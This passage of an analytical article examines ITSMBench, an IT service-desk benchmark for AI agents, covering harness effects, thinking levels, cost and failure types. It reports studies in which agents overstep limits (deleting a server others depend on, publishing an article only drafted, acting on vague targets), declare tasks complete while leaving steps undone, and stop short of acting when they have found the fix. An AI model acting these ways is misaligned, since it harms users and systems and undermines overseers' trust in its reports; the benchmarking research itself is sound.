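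Atomicwork found that Opus 5 also cost less in Pi than in Claude Code at every thinking level. A gain of seven points is too large to come from chance variation between runs. GPT-5.6's scores changed by only a point or two when Atomicwork moved it from Codex to Pi.

Atomicwork says the same models did a few points better in a minimal harness than in their providers' own. That is true of Opus 5, but the difference for GPT-5.6 is no larger than the margins. The table lists Grok 4.5 and GLM-5.2 only in Pi, so it offers no comparison between harnesses for those two models.

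According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), a harness can affect a score mainly through what it shows the model, how it runs tool calls and reads the results, whether it retries failed calls, how it summarises earlier steps, and when it stops.

Pi does very little of this by design. It gives a model just four tools, which read, write and edit files and run commands, and its instructions and tool descriptions together take up fewer than 1,000 tokens (Zechner, 2025, *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*). Zechner, who developed Pi, thinks models don't need instructions ten times as long, because the leading ones are already trained to work as coding agents.

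A model processes its instructions again at every step, so shorter instructions save money on a long ticket. This may partly explain why Opus 5 cost less in Pi. It is less clear whether the instructions also explain its higher score there. Claude Code's instructions are mostly about programming, which is little help with a malware alert, but Pi's default instructions also describe the model as a coding assistant.

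The two harnesses may also have given Opus 5 different access to the tools. Some of ITSMBench's tools use MCP, which Zechner refused to build into Pi, arguing that MCP servers fill the model's context with descriptions of tools it may never use. One popular server for controlling a web browser takes up 13,700 tokens in every session. Zechner recommends command-line programs instead, with documentation that the agent reads only when it needs to. Atomicwork doesn't explain how it connected Pi to the MCP tools. If it turned them into command-line programs, some of the seven points could come from that change.

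The rule for ending a run can matter even more. In a separate benchmark by Vibrant Labs, Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code, which ends its turn when the model replies without calling a tool. The agent could reach the simulated colleague only through a messaging tool, and when it asked a question such as "shall I proceed?" in ordinary text, the run ended. This cut short 8 of 14 runs, one of them after a single step. Vibrant Labs then let the agent resume while a task was still open. All 15 tasks ran to the end, and the score rose from 0.00 to 0.33, or five tasks out of 15.

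Fifteen tasks are too few to measure the effect precisely. The six runs in the first batch that weren't cut short also scored zero, so early stopping may not explain the whole difference. Pi's runs would probably have stopped early too, because they also end when the model replies without a tool call.

In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, ServiceNow researchers Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the harness by giving the same models three kinds of access to their company's software and comparing them on 330 tasks. Agents with 83 ready-made MCP tools completed 11.5% to 18.5% of the tasks, depending on the model. Agents with a web browser completed 62.1% to 77.6%, and agents that used a terminal to call the software's programming interfaces directly completed 73.6% to 79.1%. The terminal was also much cheaper than the browser. With Claude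 Sonnet 4.6, it cost $0.78 per task, compared with $4.49.

The MCP agents did badly mainly because their tools were too narrow. An agent asked to order an iPad found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing the order, so it opened a support ticket instead. When the researchers replaced the ready-made tools with a single general one that could call any interface, the agents made up nearly all of the difference. This supports Zechner's preference for a few flexible tools, but it doesn't explain why Opus 5 did better in Pi than in Claude Code, which also has a terminal. The ServiceNow tasks were also much simpler than ITSMBench's, and most took only a few calls to one system.

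Bechard and colleagues also let an agent keep notes between tasks. Its success rate on the ServiceNow tasks rose by 3.4 points and its average cost fell by 44%, because it no longer had to rediscover how the interfaces worked. An agent that had worked at one company for months might therefore do somewhat better than one that starts every ticket without notes.

In *StarHarness*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) had an AI system rewrite the harness. The system read transcripts of GPT-5.4's attempts at some of the IT service tasks in ServiceNow's EnterpriseOps-Gym and proposed one change at a time. It kept a change only if the score improved on a second group of tasks that it couldn't see. After 12 accepted changes, GPT-5.4's score on all 103 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 43.7%, and its cost per task had fallen from $1.23 to $0.58. The score rose by 15.1 points on tasks the researchers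 had kept out of the process entirely, so most of the improvement carried over to new tasks.

The same harness also helped other models. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model, rose from 18.2% to 38.8%, about level with the much stronger GPT-5.5, which scored 37.8% in the original harness.

Many of the changes were routine fixes. For example, the server rejected some requests with empty fields, so the new harness removed those fields. Codex already cleans up its tool descriptions, which prevents many such errors, and it scored 41.7% on the same tasks without any tailoring. Much of the 20-point gain therefore came from fixing problems in the original harness.

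Even with automatically optimised instructions, Pi scored only about 21% on this test, roughly half of Codex's score. On ITSMBench, the two harnesses scored almost the same with GPT-5.6. Atomicwork's conclusion that a lean harness does better may therefore depend on the interfaces in its own simulated company.

No harness wins consistently on tests of other kinds of work either. In *TxBench-PP* (2026), which covers pharmacology, Pi beat Claude Code by 4.4 points with the same Opus models and Codex by 5.5 points with the same GPT models. But on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 55.4% in Claude Code and 45.9% in a standardised harness. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT models also did better on that test in Codex than in a bare command-line harness, although the gap was 25% for GPT-5 and only 4% for the newer GPT-5.4. In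 *Harness-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 66.5 and 73.1 in seven harnesses, and Codex came second from last.

Some of these differences may be noise. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, checked for this by rerunning seven models in three harnesses without changing anything. Switching harnesses changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one did, except in particular pairings of model and harness. OpenCode, an open-source harness, trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. Opus 5 in Pi looks like another such pairing, so a company that uses a different model probably wouldn't gain seven points by switching to Pi.

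### Thinking levels

GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 scored higher with every step up in thinking, with Sol rising from 19.33% with thinking off to 39.10% at xhigh. Opus 5 did no better at medium than at low, then gained about seven points at high. Going from high to max didn't improve its score but raised its output by 56% and its cost by 41%. GLM-5.2 also gained nothing from its highest thinking level.

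The level names aren't comparable across models. The three leading models all scored between 39% and 40% when they produced between 12,200 and 12,600 tokens per trial, but Opus 5 did so at low, its lowest level in the table, Grok 4.5 at medium, and Sol at xhigh, its highest. Part of Opus 5's lead over Sol may therefore come from Atomicwork testing it at levels where it writes more.

The number of tokens a model produces doesn't fully explain its score. GLM-5.2 produced about 21,900 tokens at its high setting and passed fewer than 20% of the tasks. At around 17,500 tokens, Grok 4.5 in Pi was almost seven points ahead of Opus 5 in Claude Code.

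More thinking also changes what an agent does. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) sorted agents' reasoning and actions into eight categories. At higher thinking levels, agents could devote a smaller share of their reasoning to drawing conclusions from information they already had, and more to retrieving information, interpreting it, checking results and recovering from errors. The mix varied a lot from task to task, but the shift could explain why thinking helps so much on ITSMBench, where an agent has to confirm evidence in a second system before it acts.

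Thinking seems to help less with restraint, which ITSMBench also grades. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5.4 mini to fix bugs that didn't exist, so the right response was to change nothing. The model made no changes 61.5% of the time at the lowest thinking level and 65.8% at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the instructions helped more, so if a service desk agent keeps making unnecessary changes, telling it that it may leave things alone is probably a better first step than having it think more.

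More thinking can also stop helping early. *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high thinking levels. On file-storage tasks, its score rose from 8.6% at low to 41.0% at high. On IT service tasks, it rose from 1.1% at low to 6.1% at medium and stayed there at high.

Opus 5 scored the same at high and max, but it may have passed different tasks each time. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks and found that they often scored higher overall at higher effort levels, but still failed some tasks they had solved at lower ones. If the same happened with Opus 5, it would handle some tickets better with less thinking. But the models in that study couldn't tell from a task's description how much thinking it needed. A company could start every ticket at a low level and retry failures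 at a higher one, but it would need a reliable way to detect them.

### Cost per completed task

Dividing the average cost of a trial by the pass rate gives the average spent on the model for each completed task.

| Model and thinking level | Cost per trial | Pass@1 | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, high, Claude Code | $1.75 | 46.07% | $3.80 |
| Grok 4.5, high, Pi | $0.71 | 45.39% | $1.56 |
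| GPT-5.6 Sol, off, Codex | $0.81 | 19.33% | $4.19 |

With thinking off, Sol cost more per completed task than the $3.91 it cost at xhigh, even though a trial at xhigh cost almost twice as much. Sol also cost more per trial with thinking off than at low ($0.81 against $0.75), although it produced fewer output tokens with thinking off. The extra money must have gone on input tokens, which customers also pay for. An agent that doesn't think ahead may take more steps, and the model has to process the growing record of its work at each step.

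Something similar happened in *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test in which agents have to work out how to use unfamiliar tools. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low reasoning and 9,741 at medium. This is partly because the total includes tokens from failed attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figure hardly changed with the reasoning level.

Grok 4.5 at low thinking has the lowest cost per completed task in ITSMBench's table, at $1.01. But it fails 70% of the time, and that figure leaves out the cost of finding and fixing the failures. At high thinking, Grok costs 41 cents more per trial and completes about 16 more tasks in every hundred, which comes to $2.61 for each extra completed task ($0.41 ÷ 0.157). That is worth paying if a failed ticket takes a technician even ten minutes to fix.

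Opus 5 in Claude Code looks much worse by the same calculation. At high thinking, it costs $1.04 more per trial than Grok 4.5 and scores only 0.68 points higher, so each extra completed task costs about $153. But if Opus 5 did score 50.56% in Pi, where it also costs less, each extra task would cost at most about $20. Whether Opus 5 is worth its price could therefore depend on the harness.

### A finder and a finisher

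Atomicwork proposes using Grok 4.5 as a "finder" that passes what it found to Opus 5, the "finisher". In Atomicwork's release, Grok 4.5 has the highest discovery rate, finding the right interfaces 83.0% of the time, compared with 70.2% for Opus 5. Opus 5 has the highest execution rate, completing 63.5% of tasks once it has the right tools. New Measure's Arushi Gandhi similarly argues that companies will need a "constellation of orchestrated models".

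Multiplying Grok's discovery rate by Opus 5's execution rate gives a rough estimate of 52.7% for the pair (0.830 × 0.635). That is only about two points above the 50.56% that Atomicwork reports for the best single model. The pair might do better, because the same calculation for Opus 5 alone gives 44.6%, which is lower than its actual score.

One possible reason is that an agent can sometimes pass without finding every interface that the makers counted as correct. For Opus 5 to reach 50.56%, it would have to pass about 20% of the trials in which discovery failed. If the pair also passed 20% of the trials in which Grok's discovery failed, it would score about 56%, a useful gain but only about five more tasks out of 89.

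Even 56% may be optimistic. The estimate assumes that nothing gets lost when one model hands over to the other, and that Opus 5 would be just as good at finishing the tasks for which only Grok can find the tools. Those tasks may well be harder in other ways too.

The handover could be difficult because finding the tools is part of the investigation. In the invented version of Nadia Rahman's case, the agent has no particular reason to look for a forwarding rule in her mailbox until it sees the foreign sign-in in Okta. A finder that only looked up interfaces might miss the mailbox settings. A finder that investigated properly would do much of the finisher's work, and the finisher would then have to trust its conclusions or repeat the investigation.

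Malay and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four setups in EnterpriseOps-Gym. In the first, it worked alone. In the second, it wrote a plan and then carried it out. In the third, it also split the plan into smaller jobs and gave each to a separate subagent. In the fourth, the researchers gave it plans written by human experts. The table shows the share of tasks it completed in three areas of work.

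| Setup | IT service | Customer service | Human resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 17.6% | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| Planner and executor | 22.2% | 27.4% | 30.4% |
| Planner and subagents | 20.0% | 16.2% | 18.5% |
| Human-written plan | 33.3% | 55.7% | 56.5% |

Planning first helped in all three areas. Adding subagents removed some or all of that gain, and in customer service and human resources the result was worse than with one agent. Malay and colleagues attribute this to how each step in the tasks depends on earlier results, as it does in most ITSMBench investigations.

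These setups each used a single model, so the gain from planning didn't come from combining different models' strengths. A second experiment did mix models, with weaker open models carrying out Sonnet 4.5's plans. The weaker models improved by 5 to 13 points. On IT service tasks, the best of them, Kimi K2, reached 18.1%, about the same as Sonnet 4.5 working alone and below the 22.2% Sonnet 4.5 reached with its own plan. Mixing models this way could save money, but it didn't beat using Sonnet 4.5 for both planning and execution. Atomicwork's proposal is different because each of its two models would be the better one at its part of the job.

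The human-written plans helped most, but they came from experts who had already worked through the task, so they show how much agents could gain from better planning rather than what a second model could provide. The agents also received the right tools at the start. Adding up to 15 irrelevant tools didn't lower Sonnet 4.5's score, but picking the right tools from that set is far easier than the search ITSMBench requires. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the handover than about the value of a good finder.

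It is also fairly old. Malay and colleagues published it in March 2026, when their best model completed 37.4% of all tasks. By July, Claude Fable 5 had reached 51% on a version that Artificial Analysis adapted to its own harness. Newer models may plan better on their own and so gain less from a separate planning step.

A simpler way to mix models is to send each ticket to the one most likely to solve it. At least one model solved 73 of the 89 tasks, which suggests that this could help, but choosing the right model is hard. Bechard and colleagues found the same problem when they combined a terminal and a browser. With Sonnet 4.6, always choosing the right agent, terminal or browser, would have completed 89.1% of the ServiceNow tasks. A single agent with access to both completed 72.1%, slightly less than the terminal agent alone, and cost almost four times as much. It used the browser for 82%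 of its calls, despite instructions to prefer the terminal for work with data. The stronger Opus 4.6 did better with both, completing 83.0% of tasks compared with 79.1% with the terminal alone.

Atomicwork could test its proposal by running Grok 4.5 as finder and Opus 5 as finisher in Pi, then running Opus 5 in both roles with the same handover. The second run is needed because a separate search stage might improve results by itself, as planning first did for Sonnet 4.5, and a company could get that benefit with one model.

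## Where do the agents go wrong?

Atomicwork separates failures that happen before an agent has found the tools it needs (discovery) from those that happen afterwards (execution). Grok 4.5 has the best discovery rate (83.0%) and Opus 5 the best execution rate (63.5%). But according to Atomicwork's release, Opus 5 has the lowest discovery rate of any model (70.2%), and Grok 4.5 ranks near the bottom on execution. GPT-5.6 Sol comes between them on both measures.

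Atomicwork doesn't define either rate in the release or in the text of its web page. The discovery rate could be the share of trials in which an agent found every interface the task needs, or the average share of those interfaces that it found. An agent that finds eight of the ten necessary interfaces in every task would have a discovery rate of zero by the first definition and 80% by the second.

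### How Grok 4.5 can finish badly and still score 45%

Grok 4.5 gets more chances to finish. Suppose that both rates count whole trials and that no agent passes without finding the right tools. This is how 100 attempts by each model would then turn out:

| Outcome | Grok 4.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't find the tools | 17.0 | 29.8 |
| Found the tools but failed the task | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| Passed | 45.4 | 44.6 |

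The figure for Grok 4.5's passes is its actual score in Pi at high thinking, and the figure for Opus 5's is the product of its two rates. Grok 4.5 fails more often after finding the tools, but it finds them about 13 more times, so the two models have almost the same number of passes.

This explains the score but conflicts with the claim that Grok 4.5 ranks near the bottom at finishing tasks. In the table, Grok 4.5 completes about 55% of the tasks for which it has the tools (45.4 ÷ 83.0). Sol scored 35.51% in Codex at high thinking, and switching to Pi changed its scores by only a point or two. Even if Sol found the tools only as often as Opus 5 did, it could complete at most about 53% of the tasks for which it had them. GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM-5.2 scored much lower still, so Grok 4.5 would rank second of the five. Atomicwork must have defined the rates differently, or Grok 4.5 must have done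 worse in the runs behind the August release than in the September table.

It is also possible that Grok 4.5 is no worse than Opus 5 at finishing the same tasks. Each model's execution rate covers only the tasks for which that model found the tools, and Grok 4.5 may find them for some hard tasks where Opus 5 doesn't. Suppose that, out of every hundred tasks, both models found the tools for 70 and did equally well on them, while Grok 4.5 alone found the tools for another 13 and passed only about 6% of those. Its execution rate would still fall to 55%. Comparing the two models on the tasks for which both found the tools would settle this, but Atomicwork hasn't published those figures.

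Coding agents also often fail after finding the right place to work. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits 16,758 runs into searching, reading and editing, and judges each stage against the correct solution. In two of the three harnesses tested, 60% to 69% of the failed runs edited the correct functions but produced a wrong fix. In the table above, 69% of Grok 4.5's failures and 46% of Opus 5's come after the model has found the tools.

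### Six failure types

On its web page, Atomicwork describes six types of failure in the order they can happen on a ticket. It traces them to a common pattern in which a model matches the opening of the ticket to a familiar workflow, then follows that workflow without gathering much information about the company's systems. Atomicwork gives each type a sentence or two, with no counts or transcripts, so readers can't tell which type causes the most failures. The example for each type below is invented.

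Failures on ITSMBench would be difficult to count because one run can go wrong in several ways. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) checked 310 runs of ITBench, IBM's test of fault-finding in cloud systems, for 14 kinds of failure. Failed runs contained an average of 2.6 kinds with Gemini-3-Flash and 5.3 with the weaker GPT-OSS-120B, for which a small early mistake often led to others. Anyone counting ITSMBench's failures would have to decide whether to count every kind in a run or only the one that led to the others.

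### Believing the ticket

A sales manager writes that her VPN software, which connects her to the company's private network, is broken and needs reinstalling. The agent reinstalls it and closes the ticket. She still can't connect, because someone in HR entered the wrong end date for her contract and the system removed her access.

*FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether misleading tickets cause this kind of mistake. It used 200 scenarios on eight emulated computer networks. In 80 of them, the ticket correctly described a real fault. In 24, it named a working device as faulty, and in another 24 it gave the wrong cause. In the remaining 72, the ticket reported a fault on a healthy network. Three agents each attempted every scenario three times: Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, a specialised agent called SADE that adds troubleshooting guides to the same model,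 and a simple agent built on GPT-5.

When there was a real fault, misleading tickets did little harm. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents' diagnoses averaged 0.932 with accurate tickets, 0.957 when the ticket blamed the wrong device and 0.911 when it gave the wrong cause. Their proposed repairs were also mostly right. The agents could see the symptoms, such as a stopped program or a missing route, and dropped the ticket's explanation when it didn't match them.

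This is good evidence that current agents don't simply believe whatever users write in tickets, but ITSMBench's misleading tickets may be harder to recognize. Atomicwork designed them to mislead even careful readers, so the first few checks may well support the user's story. For instance, the sales manager's VPN software might really be out of date. ITSMBench also requires agents to make the repair and clean up afterwards, while Tseng and colleagues' agents only had to diagnose the fault and suggest a repair.

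### Settling on a familiar explanation

One morning, several employees can't sign in to the payroll system because the payroll server's security certificate has expired. The agent assumes their passwords have expired, resets them and closes the tickets. The sign-in records would have shown that the employees had used the same passwords for everything else that morning.

Sebin and colleagues found a similar problem in Gemini-3-Flash, which often noticed the right signals but finished before checking its conclusion against the state of the system. Faulty checking was 52% more common in its failed runs than in its successful ones, though it didn't always lead to failure. The model also repeated steps less often in the failed runs, which suggests that it sometimes stopped too soon.

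Their main advice is not to let the model decide when to stop. Separate software would keep the run going until a tool confirmed the repair, for example by showing that an alert had cleared. This would help with the payroll fault if the software tested a real sign-in, but not with the invented version of Nadia Rahman's case, where the security software reports no further threat while the attacker is still reading her mail. For the check to work, someone has to know which system it should cover.

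### Inventing a procedure

A manager asks for access to the mailbox of an employee on long-term leave. The company has no runbook for this. Three closed tickets show that the service desk asks HR for approval and then grants read-only access for 30 days. The agent doesn't look for these tickets. It resets the employee's password and sends the new one to the manager.

Malay and colleagues read failed runs on EnterpriseOps-Gym and found agents making things up in smaller ways. Agents often created records without looking up what those records had to link to. One agent, asked to add an HR topic under a particular category, never retrieved the list of categories, so the new topic belonged to none of them. Other agents passed IDs to tools without checking that the IDs were correct.

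*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a test built on a real ServiceNow system. In its analysis, 73.5% of errors came from models confusing a readable name, such as a username, with the internal ID that the database requires. A wrong ID is a much smaller mistake than a made-up procedure, but in both cases the model fills a gap with something plausible when the answer is in the records.

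Malay and colleagues wrote 30 tasks that agents couldn't properly complete because a policy forbade the request, a tool was missing, or something else the task required was unavailable. The right response was to decline and leave the databases unchanged. GPT-5.2 at low thinking did this most often, 53.9% of the time, though it averaged only 21.9% across the benchmark. Gemini-3-Flash had the second-best benchmark average but declined properly only 38.5% of the time. Thirty tasks are too few for a firm ranking, but the results give no sign that models that complete more work are also better at recognising work they shouldn't do.

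### Changing too much

The service desk receives a request to retire a server because an audit found that nobody had logged in to it for 90 days. The agent confirms the 90 days and deletes the server. That night, the payroll job fails because it reads a file from that server. The agent never checked whether other software used it.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents go beyond what a user wants. They took 69 routine operations jobs, such as rolling back a release or silencing an alert, and worded each request in 32 ways. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. They tested five combinations of model and harness, with no human approving the agents' actions.

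The agents acted on the wrong object or changed more than necessary in 27% to 46% of all runs, depending on the combination, and in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. These rates are high partly because most of the requests were vague by design, so they aren't error rates for ordinary tickets. The models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, were also smaller than the leading ones on ITSMBench.

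When the request named a unique target, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were fully correct. With the vaguest targets, such as "the old one", this fell to 8.6%, because agents picked a likely candidate and went ahead. Agents acted about as often when a mistake would spread to shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%).

Agents also exceeded the proper scope more often on systems that many services share. They did so in 59.8% of runs on deployment and network traffic jobs and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring jobs, but in less than 38% on every other kind of job. Atomicwork's L3 tasks involve this sort of shared infrastructure, which is a reason to expect overreach there, although Atomicwork doesn't report L2 and L3 scores separately.

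An agent can also change the right thing and still cause damage it doesn't see. Gupta and colleagues' ServiceNow system has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows that run automatically when data changes. In one of their examples, an agent assigns two devices to an employee whose security clearance allows both. The assignments leave her with more than three devices, so a workflow lowers her clearance. Another workflow then removes equipment that her lower clearance doesn't cover. The agent sees only that its two assignments succeeded.

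Four models attempted 50 tasks that had rules to follow, first with ordinary tool responses and then with those responses plus a log of every database change.

| Model | Reached the goal | Reached it without breaking a rule | Same, with the change log |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 14% |

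Without the log, GPT-5.1 completed only one of 50 tasks without breaking a rule. The log helped every model, Sonnet 4.5 most of all, but it doubled Sonnet's cost per task. Even with the log, Sonnet 4.5 reached the goal in only 58% of tasks, and it broke a rule in almost half of those. Missing information therefore explains only part of the problem. The models also failed to work out how the changes they could see should affect their next step.

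Atomicwork doesn't mention any automatic workflows in its simulated company. If there are none, ITSMBench tests whether agents check dependencies they could look up, but not whether they can cope with side effects hidden from them.

### Doing too little

An agent investigating Nadia's alert finds the attacker's session still open. It writes an accurate summary in the ticket, recommends that someone end the session, and stops. The attacker keeps reading her mail until a human opens the ticket. Atomicwork reports that agents stop short of acting even when they have worked out the right fix, unless a policy explicitly requires them to carry it out.

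Agents refused outright in no more than 2.5% of runs. When they didn't act, they more often asked a question or ended with a plan, an analysis or a dry run. The harness made a large difference. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of its runs in the Codex harness but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where 25.7% of its runs ended in plans and other unfinished work. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes it easier to ask the user questions.

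Asking for clarification can be the best response to a vague request, and the agents did ask more when the target was unclear. But a question may go unanswered on ITSMBench, so some of the failures that Atomicwork calls "too afraid to act" could be reasonable caution. Caution doesn't justify leaving an attacker's session open when the agent's instructions were to contain the threat.

Telling agents to act more readily could make them overstep more often. In Ji and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of runs, far more often than any other model. It had the highest share of fully correct runs (36.8%) and the highest share of runs in which it overstepped (46.3%). Under Atomicwork's strict grading, an agent fails a ticket if it does too little or too much, so new instructions that help it pass some tickets may make it fail others.

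### Stopping half-finished

A contractor leaves the company, and the agent disables her login and closes the ticket. But her laptop is still assigned to her in the equipment inventory, and her personal access key for the company's code still works. She is also still on the on-call schedule, so the next urgent alert at night goes to her.

Malay and colleagues saw agents declare tasks complete before taking every step and miss follow-up actions that company policy requires when a record changes. In one published example, an agent had to attach a help article to a customer's support case and email the customer a proposed solution. It attached the right article but labelled it "resolution", although policy required "suggested" for an article found by automatic search. It then failed to send the email because it didn't have the address, which it could have found by following the case record to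 the contact and then to the user.

An agent that did this on ITSMBench would have failed the ticket despite having the right answer. Malay and colleagues also sorted their checks into three groups and found that agents did worst on permissions and required procedures, and better at achieving the user's main goal and keeping the records consistent. A user who checked only whether her request had gone through would miss many of these failures.

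Longer tasks give agents more chances to make such mistakes. The commercial models in Malay and colleagues' test completed about 35% of tasks that took a human expert four steps, but fewer than 20% of those that took 16. Some runs may also end early because of the harness, as Vibrant Labs found with Claude Code.

### When more investigation doesn't help

Atomicwork says a human expert would keep testing an explanation before acting on it, whereas the models took shortcuts. That advice makes sense for the payroll ticket, but longer investigations can also produce mistakes. On ITBench-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of IBM's fault-finding test, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Models that investigated at length tended to name harmless symptoms, or the tool that had injected the fault, as additional causes.

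The scoring accounts for part of this. A model scores zero on an attempt if it misses any true cause. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its answers that are correct, so naming the one true cause along with two symptoms scores 33%. Sebin and colleagues, who saw Gemini-3-Flash stop too early, counted only how many of the true causes a model finds. Under that rule, extra causes don't lower the score, as long as the list stays within its limit of a few entries. The two scoring rules therefore favour opposite habits. ITSMBench penalises both missed and false causes because an agent that misses the cause leaves the fault in place, and one that acts on a false cause may change something it shouldn't.

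The turn counts also come from different models, so they don't show that GPT-5.5 would do worse if it investigated for longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview may have taken 83 turns because it was already having difficulty. On ITSMBench itself, Sol and Grok 4.5 scored higher with every increase in thinking.

FaulT-Bench gives clearer evidence of harm. The right answer for its 72 healthy networks was that nothing was wrong. The agents usually disproved the fault in the ticket, but some then kept looking until they found a harmless condition to blame. Claude Code reported a fault in 11% of the runs in which it gave an answer, the GPT-5 agent in 16% and SADE in 24%. SADE raised the most false alarms even though its reasoning was the best supported by evidence. Tseng and colleagues think its troubleshooting guides gave it more things to find.

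ITSMBench also tests the agents on reworded versions of these tickets. When a non-technical user confidently blamed a specific part, the agents reported a fault in 16% of answered runs. The rate rose to 35% when the user sounded unsure of the cause, and to 47% when the ticket also left out details such as device names and addresses. A vague complaint gives an agent no definite claim to test and rule out. On the vaguest tickets, Claude Code ran out of turns before answering in almost half of its runs.

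For a ticket like that, asking the user which device failed and when would probably help more than another 20 checks. Before the agent blames an unusual setting, it could check whether that setting would produce the reported symptom and whether it changed when the trouble began. If no setting passes both checks, the agent should be able to stop and report that it found no fault. ITSMBench probably doesn't reward this much, since every task contains a trap. An agent tuned to do well on it could learn to suspect a hidden problem behind every ticket.

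More investigation also doesn't help an agent that has already found the cause. The agent that disabled the contractor's login needed a list of the other systems to update. Gupta and colleagues' agents needed to see what had changed after each action, which they couldn't have learned by studying the ticket longer.

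## How does it compare with other tests of AI on IT work?

ServiceNow's EnterpriseOps-Gym, which came out in March 2026, has a section of IT service management (ITSM) tasks, so ITSMBench isn't the first ITSM benchmark. Atomicwork says it is, both on its web page and in its August release, which describes the first benchmark of how well models and agent frameworks "perform real-world IT Service Management work".

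### Earlier tests

WorkArena, from 2024, tests agents on common office tasks in ServiceNow's software, which they operate through a web browser. Malay and colleagues list it with 33 tasks and only seven database tables. Its successor, WorkArena++, came out the same year with 682 tasks of 30 to 50 steps each, built from 341 templates. Companies also use ServiceNow for work outside IT, so only part of each test concerns ITSM. However, Bechard and colleagues chose ServiceNow as their example of ITSM software when they compared browsers and terminals in April 2026.

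In *ITBench*, from 2025, IBM's Jha, Arora and colleagues tested agents on 102 scenarios about running IT systems. In one example from its code repository, a shop's checkout service has a high error rate. In others, the agent checks whether machines comply with a new security rule, or looks for the cause of a cost overrun. The agents solved about 11.4% of the reliability problems, 25.2% of the security problems and 25.8% of the financial ones. These tasks resemble Atomicwork's L3, and no employee is waiting for a reply, so ITBench alone wouldn't refute a claim about service desks. Artificial Analysis and IBM launched a new version in May 2026 and called it the first benchmark for "agentic enterprise IT tasks", although the original had come out a year earlier.

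EnterpriseOps-Gym is the most serious challenge to Atomicwork's claim because it includes work that any service desk would recognise as ITSM. In one task, engineers have replaced a part in a core network switch and the agent has to close the job. It must link the change to the related incidents and problem records, check that nothing blocks the closure, write the closing notes and tell the person who reported the fault.

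A narrower, more defensible claim is that every ITSMBench ticket requires evidence from at least two systems and that the agent has to find the interfaces itself. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, only the "hybrid" tasks involve more than one area of work, usually two. Atomicwork also ran its tickets in several harnesses and published the results with the benchmark.

The design of ITSMBench is not new outside ITSM. Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, had already released *AutomationBench*, a test with 47 simulated applications and about 500 endpoints (Shepard and Salimans, 2026). Agents must find the right endpoints, follow company policies and disregard misleading records. The tasks come from sales, marketing, operations, customer support, finance and HR. ITSMBench appears to be the first public test to apply this design to IT tickets. This is a contribution because handling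 a malware alert or a half-finished migration requires different knowledge from handling a sales lead.

### Atomicwork's three criticisms of EnterpriseOps-Gym

EnterpriseOps-Gym has 1,150 tasks in eight areas: ITSM, customer service, HR, email, calendars, Microsoft Teams, file storage and hybrid tasks. Its simulated company has 164 database tables and 512 tools, 93 of them for ITSM. More than 160 people worked on the test over about four months, and each task cost roughly $100. They carried out each task by hand, in nine steps on average and 34 at most, and wrote database queries to check the result.

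They also tried draft tasks on GPT-5, Gemini and Claude and removed the trivial ones, so scores are low partly because the tasks were chosen to be hard, as they were in ITSMBench. The databases for an average task hold 3,443 rows, more than twice the 1,300 records in the one ITSMBench task whose size Atomicwork reports.

Some of the tasks also contain traps. In one, a support agent named Kenji Tanaka has resolved incident INC0000004, a failed VPN connection, and needs to draft a help article and link it to the incident. Two companies in the database have an incident with that number, and the obvious look-up returns the wrong one. The wrong incident's status, description and assignee don't match the request, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked the article to it. Tanaka had asked for a draft, but the model also published the article, because the tool does so by default.

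Atomicwork's first criticism is that agents receive the tools at the start, so the results don't measure how well agents find them. This is true of the main experiments. Malay and colleagues provided the tools on purpose, to test planning and execution separately from the search for tools.

The second criticism is that the grading is coarse. Atomicwork says a task can pass when the agent has met the main goal and caused no major damage, even if much of the work is unfinished. But an agent passes a task only if it satisfies every check, and tasks have 5.3 checks on average and up to 44. The criticism can therefore only be about how much of the work the checks cover.

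On coverage, Atomicwork has a point. Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) includes a sample task in which the agent prepares for an audit. It has to:

- create a copy-protected folder with four documents, one of them showing revenue of $47.2 million
- star the folder and share it with two auditors until 28 February
- mark two incidents as resolved and document them as ready for the audit
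- delete an obsolete budget report

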